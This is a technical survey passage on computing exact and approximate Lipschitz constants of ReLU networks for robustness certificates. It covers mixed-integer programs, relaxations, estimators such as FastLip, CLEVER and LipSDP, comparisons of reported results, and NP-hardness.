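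With 100 classes there are 9,900 differences and 100 unit vectors, but their hull has a short description. It is the set of vectors z = z⁺ − z⁻ where z⁺ and z⁻ have no negative entries, the entries of each add up to at most 1, and the sum for z⁺ is at least the sum for z⁻.

The unit vectors make the cross-norm a true norm. Without them, a change that raised every logit equally would have size zero, but a norm must give every nonzero change a positive size. Including such changes can only weaken the certificate, as it does with a single constant for the whole list of logits. Suppose the two neurons of the running example are the logits of two classes, and we add 5x1 to both. Their difference is still the running example, with an L-infinity constant of 2. But the first logit has gradient (6, 1) where neuron 1 is on, so the cross-norm constant is 7, and the certified radius is 3.5 times smaller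 than necessary. Requiring the sums for z⁺ and z⁻ to be equal removes the unit vectors. The result is no longer a norm, but the certificate is still valid and the program is still linear.

Jordan and Dimakis tested the idea on networks with 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and 100 classes, trained on synthetic data to an accuracy of at least 65%. They ran ten trials, each with a newly trained network and 20 random data points, and used an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around each point. They fixed i as the predicted class, which left 99 differences per point.

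| Method | Mean time | Mean value |
|---|---|---|
| A separate program for each logit difference | 97.7 s | 72.1 |
| Cross-norm for class i | 6.2 s | 350.2 |
| One program that selects among the differences | 7.0 s | 350.2 |

The cross-norm was about 16 times faster, and its value was about 4.9 times larger. The program in the last row covers only the logit differences, without the unit vectors, so it should return the largest of their constants exactly. It also gave 350.2, which casts doubt on Jordan and Dimakis's interpretation that the cross-norm is faster but gives a looser bound on robustness.

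The likely explanation is that the formula for the first row takes the minimum over the other classes. If the experiment followed the formula, 72.1 is the average constant of the least steep difference and 350.2 is that of the steepest. The cross-norm would then give a constant no larger than that of the steepest difference, and 72.1 would be unsafe as a single constant for all classes. A certificate that divides each margin by its own constant could still give a larger radius, because the steepest difference may belong to a class with a large margin. The gain could range from none to roughly the same factor of 4.9.

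### Why the l2 norm is different

The l2 norm of the gradient, √(g1² + … + gd²), is not piecewise linear. The l2 ball is round and has no facets, so no finite list of linear objectives gives this norm exactly.

A polytope can approximate the Euclidean ball. In the plane, the largest of g · v over eight evenly spaced unit vectors v is at least 92.4% of the length of g, because one of the eight is always within 22.5 degrees of g. The approximation takes much more computation in higher dimensions. For d inputs, Knauer and colleagues get within a factor (β − 1)/β of the true maximum by using polytopes whose number of facets grows as β^d. For 90% accuracy, β is 10, so the number of facets grows tenfold with each additional input.

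LipBaB searches regions of the input space directly. As Splittgerber notes, it works for every p-norm, because the l2 norm of a single known gradient is easy to compute.

### Quadratic programs

Sbihi and colleagues include the l2 norm by allowing quadratic objectives and constraints. Their programs also compute slopes in the opposite direction from LipMIP. Instead of propagating output weights back to the inputs, they send a small input change v forward through the network. Each layer multiplies the change by its weights, and then by the neurons' states:

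v1 = W1 v, then v2 = W2 Diag(a1) v1, and so on to the output.

Here a1 lists all the states in the first hidden layer. The program maximises the size of the output change over the input x, the states and v, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ 1. It uses the same norm for inputs and outputs. Sbihi and colleagues keep products of two variables, such as Diag(a1) v1 and the similar products in the ordinary forward pass, as quadratic constraints.

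The three norms differ in how the program limits v and measures the output change:

- For p = 2, the sum of squares of v is at most 1, and the objective is the sum of squares of the output change.
- For p = 1, the absolute values of v add up to at most 1, and the objective is the sum of the absolute values of the output change. Each absolute value has its own binary.
- For p = infinity, every entry of v lies between −1 and 1. The objective is Σ ηi ui, where ui is the absolute change in output i and exactly one of the binaries ηi equals 1.

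In the running example, the output change is (a1 + a2)(v1 + v2), where v1 and v2 now denote the two entries of v. Only one neuron can be on at a time, so the maximum output change is the maximum of v1 + v2. This is 2 for p = infinity, at v = (1, 1); √2 for p = 2, at v = (1/√2, 1/√2); and 1 for p = 1, at v = (1, 0).

The program for p = 1 uses one binary variable for each entry of v to compute the absolute values in the constraint |v1| + … + |vd| ≤ 1. These binary variables are unnecessary because the constraint defines a convex set, which can be described with the linear inequalities −ri ≤ vi ≤ ri for each i and r1 + … + rd ≤ 1.

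For a network with one output, sending changes forward removes the need for sign variables. If v gives an output change of −4, then −v gives 4, so the program can maximise the output change without taking its absolute value. The product inequalities from LipMIP can replace each product of a state and a bounded number. The l1 and l-infinity constants can then each be computed with a single mixed-integer linear program whose only binaries are the neurons' states. For q, the output change is (a1 − 2a2)(v1 + v2), and its maximum under the l-infinity norm is 4, at v = (−1, −1) with only neuron 2 on. LipMIP therefore needs sign variables only because it computes the gradient backward. With several outputs, a forward program needs binaries for the outputs, while a backward program needs them for the inputs, so the forward version suits classifiers with many inputs and few classes.

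The l2 constant of a network with one output also becomes easier to compute. The objective is linear, and the only quadratic part left is the convex constraint v1² + … + vd² ≤ 1. MOSEK's *Mixed integer optimization* covers such problems, which combine integer variables with convex constraints, but states that an exact solution may take too long in many practical cases. With several outputs, the program has to maximise a sum of squares, which is not a convex problem. Quadratic constraints can also describe an input region that is an l2 ball, which LipMIP could only enclose in a polytope.

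Sbihi and colleagues expect their constraints to reduce the search, but it is not known whether any of this is faster in practice. Their later conference abstract, *Mixed-integer quadratic programming formulations for computing the Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks* (Sbihi, Couellan and Jan, 2024), announces a comparison with existing methods but gives no figures. The group does not appear to have published the results since.

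### Converting an l2 bound

Many methods bound only the l2 constant, so researchers often convert the result. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Apply it to the vector of absolute slopes and a vector of d ones, whose length is √d:

|g1| + … + |gd| ≤ √d · √(g1² + … + gd²).

In every linear region, the l1 norm of the gradient is at most √d times its l2 norm, so the l-infinity Lipschitz constant is at most √d times the l2 constant, or 28 times for 784 inputs. The conversion is exact if all 784 entries of the gradient with the largest l2 norm have equal magnitude. If the gradient in every region has only one nonzero entry, its l1 and l2 norms are equal, and the converted bound is 28 times too large even when the l2 constant is exact.

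An l2 bound is also a valid bound on the L1 constant, with no conversion factor, because the largest |gi| is never more than the l2 norm of g. It can still be up to √d times too large, this time when all the entries of g are equal. In the running example, the gradient (1, 1) has l2 norm √2. The converted L-infinity bound is therefore √2 · √2 = 2, which is exact, while √2 overestimates the L1 constant of 1.

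According to their appendix, Jordan and Dimakis multiplied l2 bounds by √d for both constants. For the L1 constant this makes other methods look worse than they are. One of these is LipSDP, which bounds the l2 constant with semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices. If they applied the factor as described, dividing it out changes the average overestimates of the L1 constant as follows:

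| Networks | Inputs | LipSDP as reported | LipSDP without the factor | FastLip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 16 | 560% | 65% | 168% |
| Trained on synthetic data | 10 | 432% | 68% | 157% |
| Digits 1 and 7, radius 0.1 | 784 | 16,147% | 480% | 43% |

With the correction, LipSDP becomes tighter than FastLip on the two smaller sets of networks. On the digit networks, FastLip remains far tighter, but LipSDP's bound falls from 162 times the true constant to about 6 times.

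## Upper bounds from relaxed programs, and how far other estimates miss

Solving the mixed-integer program exactly can take minutes even for networks with a few dozen neurons, so a faster bound is often more practical. For a robustness guarantee, the bound may be too high but never too low. A user can get such a bound from LipMIP's program without solving it fully, and several other methods also give bounds or estimates. Comparing each result with the exact Lipschitz constant gives its error.

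### Stopping before the exact answer

The LP relaxation keeps every solution of the mixed-integer program, so its maximum is a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis call it LipLP.

Stopping the solver early also gives a valid upper bound. During branch and bound, the solver keeps a list of open subproblems, each with its own LP maximum. The steepest linear region either lies in an open subproblem or is no steeper than the best solution found so far. The Lipschitz constant therefore cannot exceed the larger of the best value so far and the highest LP maximum on the list.

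For networks in general position, the solver's best solution gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The solution consists of an input and an activation pattern possible at that input, so its gradient norm is one the network attains. For other networks, the solver may combine ReLU states that are compatible only at a kink, and the norm from its best solution can exceed the true constant.

For the running example on [−1,1]², the L-infinity bounds and the radii they certify at (1, 1) are:

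| Method | L-infinity bound | Certified radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 4 | 0.25 |
| LP relaxation | 8/3 | 0.375 |
| Exact solution | 2 | 0.5 |

The relaxation's solution is x = (0, 0) with both states at 2/3. There, the relaxation assigns each gradient entry the value 4/3, although the real gradient is zero. A solver that stops after its first branch still has an upper bound of 8/3, which gives a certified radius of 0.375. Its best solution has value 2, so finishing the search could raise that radius to at most 0.5.

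Using the value of the best solution found so far in place of the upper bound would be unsafe. If the solver had found only the pattern (0, 0), that value would be 0, and dividing the margin by it would certify an unlimited radius at (1, 1).

### FastLip

The bound of 4 comes from intervals alone. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced FastLip, which extends this interval calculation to networks of any depth. FastLip uses bounds on the pre-activations to find the stable neurons, then works through the layers. For each slope, it tracks a fixed part C from neurons that are always on, and lower and upper limits L and U on what the undecided neurons can add. The absolute slope is at most the larger of |C + L| and |C + U|, and the dual norm of these maxima bounds the Lipschitz constant. In the running example both neurons are undecided, so C = 0, L = 0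 and U = 2 for each input, and the L-infinity bound is 2 + 2 = 4.

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes FastLip as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule. The original FastLip takes its pre-activation bounds from a companion method called Fast-Lin. Jordan and Dimakis's implementation uses plain intervals instead, so the version they tested may give looser bounds than the original.

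For the L-infinity constant, the LP relaxation is never worse than FastLip with the same intervals, because its constraints include those intervals. For the L1 constant, Jordan and Dimakis report identical average errors for the two methods in all four of their tests. The likely cause is the relaxation of the maximum over gradient entries. In the running example, the LP limits each entry to 4/3, but the relaxed form of max(g1, g2) can reach 7/3, which is worse than the interval bound of 2. Maximising one entry at a time avoids this problem and gives an L1 bound of 4/3, compared with the true constant of 1.

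### How much time early stopping saves

Jordan and Dimakis measured the trade-off on two sets of networks, with every input between 0 and 1. One set had random weights, 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They trained the other set on synthetic data, random points in ten dimensions that take the label of the nearest of 20 "leader" points. They stopped the solver at different optimality gaps and compared its upper bound with the exact L-infinity constant:

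| Stopping point | Random networks: mean time | Mean overestimate | Synthetic data: mean time | Mean overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP relaxation only | 0.02 s | 462% | 0.03 s | 390% |
| Gap of 100% | 133 s | 92% | 15 s | 70% |
| Gap of 10% | 356 s | 9.4% | 51 s | 8.8% |
| Gap of 1% | 358 s | 0.7% | 60 s | 0.6% |
| Full solution | 363 s | 0 | 60 s | 0 |

Jordan and Dimakis conclude that reasonable upper bounds can take much less time to compute than exact values. The table supports this only if a bound almost twice the exact value is acceptable. On the random networks, stopping at a 10% gap saved 7 of 363 seconds. The LP relaxation is thousands of times faster, but its bound is 462% too high, which reduces the certified radius to less than a fifth of what the exact constant would give.

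The solver finds a nearly steepest region fairly early and spends most of the remaining time proving that no region is much steeper. Gurobi measures the gap relative to the best solution found, so at a gap of 100% the upper bound is at most twice that solution. On the random networks, this upper bound averaged 1.92 times the true constant, so the best solution had already reached at least 96% of the true constant on average. On the synthetic data, it had reached at least 85% on average.

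Individual networks differed widely from these averages. The standard deviation of the full solution time was 305 seconds for the random networks and 64 seconds for the others, in each case about as large as the mean.

Stopping LipMIP early on wider networks can leave a very poor upper bound. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave it 1,000 seconds on networks of three widths with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP found the exact constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds. With 64 neurons, it ran out of time with an upper bound of 102.64, while multiplying the layers' constants gave 33.02 almost instantly. With 128 neurons, LipMIP's bound was 456.89 and the product of the layers' constants was 49.39.

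This should not happen for a network with one output, because the interval bound can't exceed the product of the layers' l-infinity constants, and the LP relaxation can't exceed the interval bound. But Shi and colleagues consider classifiers with several outputs, for which LipMIP also maximises over the vector z that weights the outputs. Interval propagation treats the entries of z separately, so it adds up contributions from all the outputs, whereas the layer product uses only the largest. This probably explains the poor bounds, and running one program per output would avoid the problem. The layer product also takes very little computation, so one can compute it as well and keep the smaller bound, which is still valid.

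### Estimates from other methods

CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, computes the dual norm of the gradient at many random points, groups the points into batches, and keeps the largest norm in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and uses the fitted limit as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a guaranteed bound.

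Sampling is unreliable when the steepest region is small. The running example has a nonzero gradient on a quarter of the square [−1,1]², so a thousand random points are practically certain to include a steep one. On [−0.51, 0.51]², the gradient is nonzero only in two corners that make up 0.04% of the area, and a thousand random points miss both corners about two times in three. When they miss, the largest sampled gradient norm is 0, although the Lipschitz constant is 2.

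SeqLip, from *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018), splits a network into pairs of consecutive layers. For each pair, it looks for the neuron slopes that stretch an input change most in the l2 norm, then multiplies the resulting stretch factors. Solving these subproblems exactly would give an upper bound but is intractable even for small networks, so the practical version uses a greedy search. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) points out that the greedy search may underestimate the constant.

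Fazlyab and colleagues' method, LipSDP, uses the fact that a change in a ReLU's output is always between 0 and 1 times the change in its pre-activation. This gives one quadratic inequality per neuron. LipSDP then uses semidefinite programming to find the weighted combination of these inequalities that implies the smallest l2 Lipschitz bound. The result is a guaranteed upper bound when each neuron has one nonnegative weight.

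LiPopt, from *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020), treats the neurons' slopes as variables and writes the gradient norm as the maximum of a polynomial in them. It then solves a sequence of linear programs to get guaranteed upper bounds. Programs of higher degree give tighter bounds but are much larger, so the method works best for networks with few connections. The experiments focus on the l-infinity norm.

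LiPopt lets a slope take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the input. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* ties each slope v to its neuron's pre-activation z with two polynomial conditions:

v(v − 1) = 0 and (v − 1/2)z ≥ 0.

The first makes v either 0 or 1, and the second makes it match the sign of z. Semidefinite programs give guaranteed upper bounds on the optimal value of this more accurate problem. For one fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, the method gave a bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds. LiPopt gave 4.68 in 71 seconds at degree 3 and ran out of memory at degree 4. The largest sampled gradient norm was 1.86, so the true constant lies between 1.86 and 2.68. On a sparser network of the same size, LiPopt at degree 4 gave a slightly tighter bound, 1.43 against 1.45, but took 128 seconds instead of 3.

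### Why ignoring the biases costs accuracy

In their global form, LipSDP, SeqLip, LiPopt and the layer product use a network's weights but not its biases, so their bounds must hold for every choice of biases. Changing both biases in the running example from −1 to 1 raises its L-infinity constant from 2 to 4. Any valid bound that ignores the biases must therefore be at least 4 for the original network too.

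LipSDP reaches this limit. Its l2 bound for the example is 2√2, and converting to the l-infinity norm multiplies that by √2, giving 4. The layer product is also 4, because the hidden layer and the output layer each have an l-infinity constant of 2.

FastLip uses the biases only to decide which neurons are stable. This gives the correct constant of 0 on [−0.4, 0.4]², where the other bounds remain at 4, but does not help on [−1,1]². The LP relaxation also uses the biases to link each neuron's state to the input, which brings its bound below 4 on [−1,1]².

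### The comparison of 2020

Jordan and Dimakis measured the errors of these estimators against their exact values. In one test, they trained 20 of the digit networks described earlier, which tell 1s from 7s, and evaluated each on 20 l-infinity balls of radius 0.1 with randomly chosen centres. In the other, they trained 20 networks on synthetic data with ten inputs and let every input range from 0 to 1. The paper is inconsistent about the sizes of these networks, but all have two or three hidden layers of 20 to 30 neurons. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and Gurobi used at most two processor threads.

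The sampling baseline used 1,000 random points, and CLEVER used 512,000. LipSDP and SeqLip are l2 methods, so their results include the conversion factor √d, which is 28 for the digit networks.

| Method | Kind of result | Digits: time | Digits: mean error | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | no guarantee | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
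| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| LP relaxation | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | intended as an upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | no guarantee | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Layer product | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant by 39% shrinks the certified radius to 72% of what the exact constant gives, and overestimating it by 213% shrinks the radius to 32%. CLEVER's errors are more serious for a guarantee, because an estimate 37% too low makes the radius about 59% too large, and you can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is too high or too low. CLEVER also took almost a third as long as the exact method on the digit networks.

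The ranking of the upper bounds reverses between the two tests. The LP relaxation and FastLip use the input region, so they do well on small balls, where many neurons are stable. Over the whole unit cube their intervals become wide, and the LP improves on FastLip by only a few percent. LipSDP gives the same bound for every region. The conversion also loosens its bound less in the cube test, where the factor is only √10, or about 3.2. Which method is tighter therefore depends on the region, the norm and the number of inputs.

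In the synthetic-data column of Jordan and Dimakis's table of L1 results, the entries for CLEVER and LipMIP are almost certainly swapped. The table gives CLEVER an error of 0% and a time of 55.8 seconds, and LipMIP an error of 4.18% and a time of 1.9 seconds. But all the errors are measured relative to LipMIP, so its own error must be 0%. The times also suggest a swap, because CLEVER took 1.8 seconds in the corresponding L-infinity test, and the 55.8-second figure has a standard deviation of 79 seconds, which is usually typical only of the mixed-integer solver. If so, CLEVER's estimates on the synthetic data were about 4% too high on average. On the random networks in the same table, they were 13% too low.

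In the L1 results for the digit networks, the layer product is 961% too high and LipSDP is 16,147% too high. Both are supposed to include the factor √d, and LipSDP is never looser than the product of the layers' l2 constants, so its error should not be the larger one. Jordan and Dimakis probably computed the layer product differently for this test, so the two figures are not comparable.

### The invalid variant of LipSDP

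According to their appendix, Jordan and Dimakis used the LipSDP-Network variant because it was the tightest. That variant is wrong because, besides one inequality per neuron, it uses inequalities that couple pairs of neurons, and these do not always hold. Pauli, Koch and colleagues disproved it with a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020).

The coupling inequality compares two neurons when the input changes. Suppose the pre-activations change by p1 and p2, and the outputs by h1 and h2. The inequality is

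(p1 − p2)(h1 − h2) ≥ (h1 − h2)².

If the pre-activations change equally, then p1 − p2 = 0 and the outputs would also have to change equally. But one neuron may be on while the other is off. In Pauli and colleagues' check with ReLU, the pre-activations of the two neurons rise from −1.5 to 0 and from 0 to 1. The output changes are 0 and 1, so the left side is 0.5 · (−1) = −0.5 and the right side is 1. (They subtract the sides, double the result and print −2. The correct value is −3, which also violates the inequality.)

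Their full counterexample is a two-neuron network that approximates the cosine function using tanh, a smooth activation function. Its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled variant accepts any positive bound. The same failure occurs for the ReLU function max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1), which has slope 1 between −1 and 1. Both pre-activations change by the same amount, so the coupling inequality forces the neurons' outputs to change equally. Since the network subtracts one from the other, the coupled variant wrongly implies that the network's output is constant. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant would reveal this error.

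Fazlyab and colleagues reported that bounds from the fully coupled variant almost coincide with a simple lower bound on the constant. They took this as evidence of accuracy, but the variant can undershoot the constant, so its values may be close to the lower bound because they are also too low.

The version with one weight per neuron remains valid. Abdeen and colleagues state the theorem in that form, as do Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. This version has fewer weights to choose, so its bound is never below that of the coupled variant. In the comparison above, the bound from a valid LipSDP would therefore have been at least 114% too high on the digit networks and at least 39% too high on the synthetic ones. The same caution applies to the L1 figures for LipSDP, including those without the factor √d.

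### Training, depth and regularisation

An inaccurate estimator can also mislead someone studying how training changes a network. If its estimate doubles, the true constant may have doubled, or the estimate may have become looser. Jordan and Dimakis therefore tracked the exact L-infinity constant of a small network during training. The network had two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons. They trained it on 256 points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and computed the constant every 25 epochs.

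The true constant rose during training, and so did the estimators' absolute errors. The estimates were therefore least reliable for the fully trained network, which is usually the one that matters.

They then repeated the training with different forms of regularisation, which are changes to the training objective that discourage extreme solutions. An l2 penalty on the weights led to a larger Lipschitz constant than no regularisation. This is surprising because smaller weights reduce the layer product, so one might expect them to reduce the true constant too. Adversarial training kept the constant lowest. It used the fast gradient sign method, which replaced every training point with a version shifted by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss.

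These results come from one architecture and one synthetic dataset with two inputs. Jordan and Dimakis chose the strength of each weight penalty so that it would not affect training accuracy, and a stronger l2 penalty could well behave differently. Fazlyab and colleagues provide some support for the adversarial training result. They found that two robust training methods greatly reduced the Lipschitz bounds they computed for MNIST classifiers, though this evidence concerns bounds rather than exact constants.

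Another experiment varied the size of the network on a single dataset of 300 points in two dimensions. Widening two hidden layers raised the true constant only slightly, while the errors of the fast estimators kept growing. Fast bounds therefore make wide networks look much steeper than narrow ones, when most of the increase is error in the bound. Adding hidden layers of 20 neurons had a much larger effect than adding width, and the estimated constants rose exponentially with depth.

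Jordan and Dimakis also plotted how both constants, taken over a very large box, were distributed across 5,000 random networks. The L1 constants were much more concentrated than the L-infinity constants.

### Bound propagation with branching

The main advance for the l-infinity norm since 2020 has come from Shi and colleagues. They bound the same forward and backward passes as LipMIP but replace the general-purpose solver with linear bound propagation. This technique bounds each quantity by a linear function of earlier ones, rather than by constants, and runs efficiently on graphics processors.

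The difficult step is again the product y = a · t, where a neuron's state a is undecided and its t may have either sign. Suppose t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then y is either t or 0, so its largest possible value is max(0, t). Shi and colleagues bound this from above by the straight line

y ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l).

With t between −1.5 and 1.5, the line allows y to be at most 0.75 at t = 0, while an interval bound allows 1.5 for every t. They prove that no other valid line is tighter. LipMIP's four product inequalities give the same line if a may take any value from 0 to 1. Bound propagation can therefore capture much of the LP relaxation's information about the backward pass without solving a linear program.

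However, it loses some information because the backward pass uses the forward pass only to identify stable neurons and ignores which inputs each state requires. For the running example on [−1,1]², it gives 4, the same as FastLip, while the LP gives 8/3.

Shi and colleagues tighten their bounds with their own branch-and-bound search. They split an undecided neuron into on and off cases, bound each case separately and keep the larger bound. They choose the neuron whose split is expected to improve the bound most, and continue until time runs out. As they describe it, a split leaves the bounds on other neurons in the same layer unchanged. In the running example, the search would then never rule out neurons 1 and 2 both being on, and the bound would stay at 4.

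The method still did well on the tested networks. For the network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, whose exact constant is 12.13, it gave an upper bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds without branching. With 64 neurons per layer, it gave 16.30 in 14 seconds, compared with 27.27 for LipSDP after conversion and 33.02 for the layer product. With 128, its bound was 28.69 after a minute.

It also handles convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. Shi and colleagues averaged their bounds over the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table compares them with RecurJac, an improved version of FastLip that they show to be a special case of their method with looser intervals:

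| Network | Layer product | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 6-layer convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 6-layer convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. The improvements are large, but the bounds for the bigger networks certify almost nothing. With a Lipschitz bound of 1.05 million for the whole list of logits, a lead of 10 between the top two logits certifies an l-infinity radius of about 0.000005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change to a pixel in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, which is hundreds of times larger. The exact constants of these networks are unknown, so it is unclear how much of each bound comes from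 the steepness of the network and how much from looseness in the bound.

A bound on the gradient can be useful even if its norm is too large for a certificate. Shi and colleagues also used their bounds to check whether raising an input always moves a network's income prediction in the same direction. If the lower bound on the slope is positive over a feature's whole range, raising that feature always raises the prediction. They proved this for weekly working hours in 98 of 100 test cases and for age in 40. With RecurJac's looser bounds, the counts were 95 and 32.

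### Faster l2 bounds

Most recent work on LipSDP is about making it faster. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) says that LipSDP-based methods are still limited to much smaller networks than the layer product can handle, even after researchers split the semidefinite program into smaller ones or solved it with first-order methods.

Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local replaces the large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. A faster variant uses closed formulas instead of semidefinite programs. Both give guaranteed upper bounds. The method also makes LipSDP local by bounding each neuron's pre-activation over the chosen region and using those bounds to narrow its range of slopes. The slope is 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Jordan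 and Dimakis had suggested a similar change for SeqLip, using intervals to remove stable neurons from its search.

As the input region shrinks, Xu and Sivaranjani's bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at its centre, which is the best possible bound when the input region lies inside one linear region of the network. On the running example, the method would give 0 on [−0.4, 0.4]², but on [−1,1]² both neurons remain undecided and the converted bound is still 4.

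ECLipsE-Gen-Local covers only the l2 norm, so an l-infinity bound from it still needs the factor √d. Xu and Sivaranjani sort earlier estimation methods by norm. The newest they list specifically for the l-infinity norm is Shi and colleagues' 2022 method, and the newest for the l1 norm is LipMIP.

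## Why no fast algorithm is expected

LipMIP's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, and faster methods can give bounds that are far from the true constant. A better algorithm could improve on both for many networks, but if some widely believed conjectures are true, no algorithm is both fast and accurate for every network.

### NP-hardness

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Here the input is the list of the network's weights and biases. Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so the problem is stated as deciding whether the Lipschitz constant is at least a given number L. An algorithm that decides this can also be used to find the constant, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

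A "yes" answer has a short proof, which is an activation pattern whose gradient norm is at least L. A single linear program can confirm that the pattern occurs on a region with nonzero volume. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, is unproven.

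Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard with a reduction, which translates every instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one. Virmaux and Scaman did this for the l2 Lipschitz constant of networks with one hidden layer in the 2018 paper that introduced SeqLip. Their theorem did not cover the l1 and l-infinity norms or rule out a fast algorithm that closely approximates the constant.

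A robustness certificate needs a proof that the Lipschitz constant is at most L. Jordan and Dimakis note that deciding whether this bound holds is coNP-complete. If every true upper bound had a short proof, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. This fits their early-stopping tests, in which the solver spent most of its time lowering the upper bound.

### Counting independent vertices with a gradient

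An approximation algorithm has ratio α if, for every network, it returns an upper bound no larger than α times the true constant. The certified radius is then at least 1/α times the radius given by the exact constant, so even a ratio of 2 would be useful. Jordan and Dimakis use a reduction from the maximum independent set problem to show that no fast algorithm is expected to achieve even much larger ratios.

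An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Finding the largest one is NP-hard, and so is approximating it closely. In a graph with n vertices, any single vertex is an independent set within a factor of n of the largest. No polynomial-time algorithm is expected to guarantee a factor of n^0.99, or of n^(1−c) for any fixed c > 0.

The reduction gives the network one input per vertex. An input near 1 means that the vertex is in the set, and an input near −1 means that it isn't. The first hidden layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1:

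ψ(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1) − 1.

The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex. If vertex i has deg(i) neighbours, the pre-activation of its neuron is

ψ(xi) − (the sum of ψ(xj) over the neighbours j) − (deg(i) + 1 − ε),

where ε is a small number that Jordan and Dimakis set to 1/(n + 2). The first two parts contain deg(i) + 1 clipped values, each contributing at most 1. The neuron is therefore on only if xi is within ε of 1 or above it, and every neighbour's input is within ε of −1 or below it. Two adjacent vertices can't both have their neurons on, because each would need the other's input to be near −1. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, each divided by deg(i) + 1.

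Take a path of three vertices, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. Here ε is 1/5, and the three pre-activations are

- ψ(x1) − ψ(x2) − 1.8
- ψ(x2) − ψ(x1) − ψ(x3) − 2.8
- ψ(x3) − ψ(x2) − 1.8

The output divides the first and third neurons by 2 and the second by 3. Four inputs show all the gradient norms that occur:

| Input | Vertices whose neurons are on | Gradient | l1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
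| (0.95, −0.95, 0.95) | 1 and 3 | (1/2, −1, 1/2) | 2 |
| (−0.95, 0.95, −0.95) | 2 | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 |
| (0.95, −0.95, 0) | 1 | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The largest independent set is {1, 3}, and the L-infinity constant is 2. The l1 norm equals the number of chosen vertices because each active neuron contributes deg(i) + 1 slopes of size 1/(deg(i) + 1), whose sizes add up to 1. Contributions from different neurons never cancel because an input near 1 receives only positive slopes and an input near −1 receives only negative ones. For vertex 2, for example, the slopes add up to −1/2 − 1/2 = −1.

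The same holds for every graph, so LipMIP could find the size of a graph's largest independent set by computing the L-infinity constant of its network on [−1, 1]ⁿ. A fast algorithm for approximating the Lipschitz constant would also give a fast approximation of that size. Jordan and Dimakis conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the L-infinity or L1 constant within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0, where d is the number of inputs.

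The theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than linearly in n. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) restate the result as NP-hardness, so P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

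Both papers also overstate the factor by describing it as nearly the size of the network's description. The proof gives a factor of nearly n for a graph with n vertices. Such a graph can have about n²/2 edges, and each edge adds weights to the network. When it has that many, the factor is only about the square root of the description's size.

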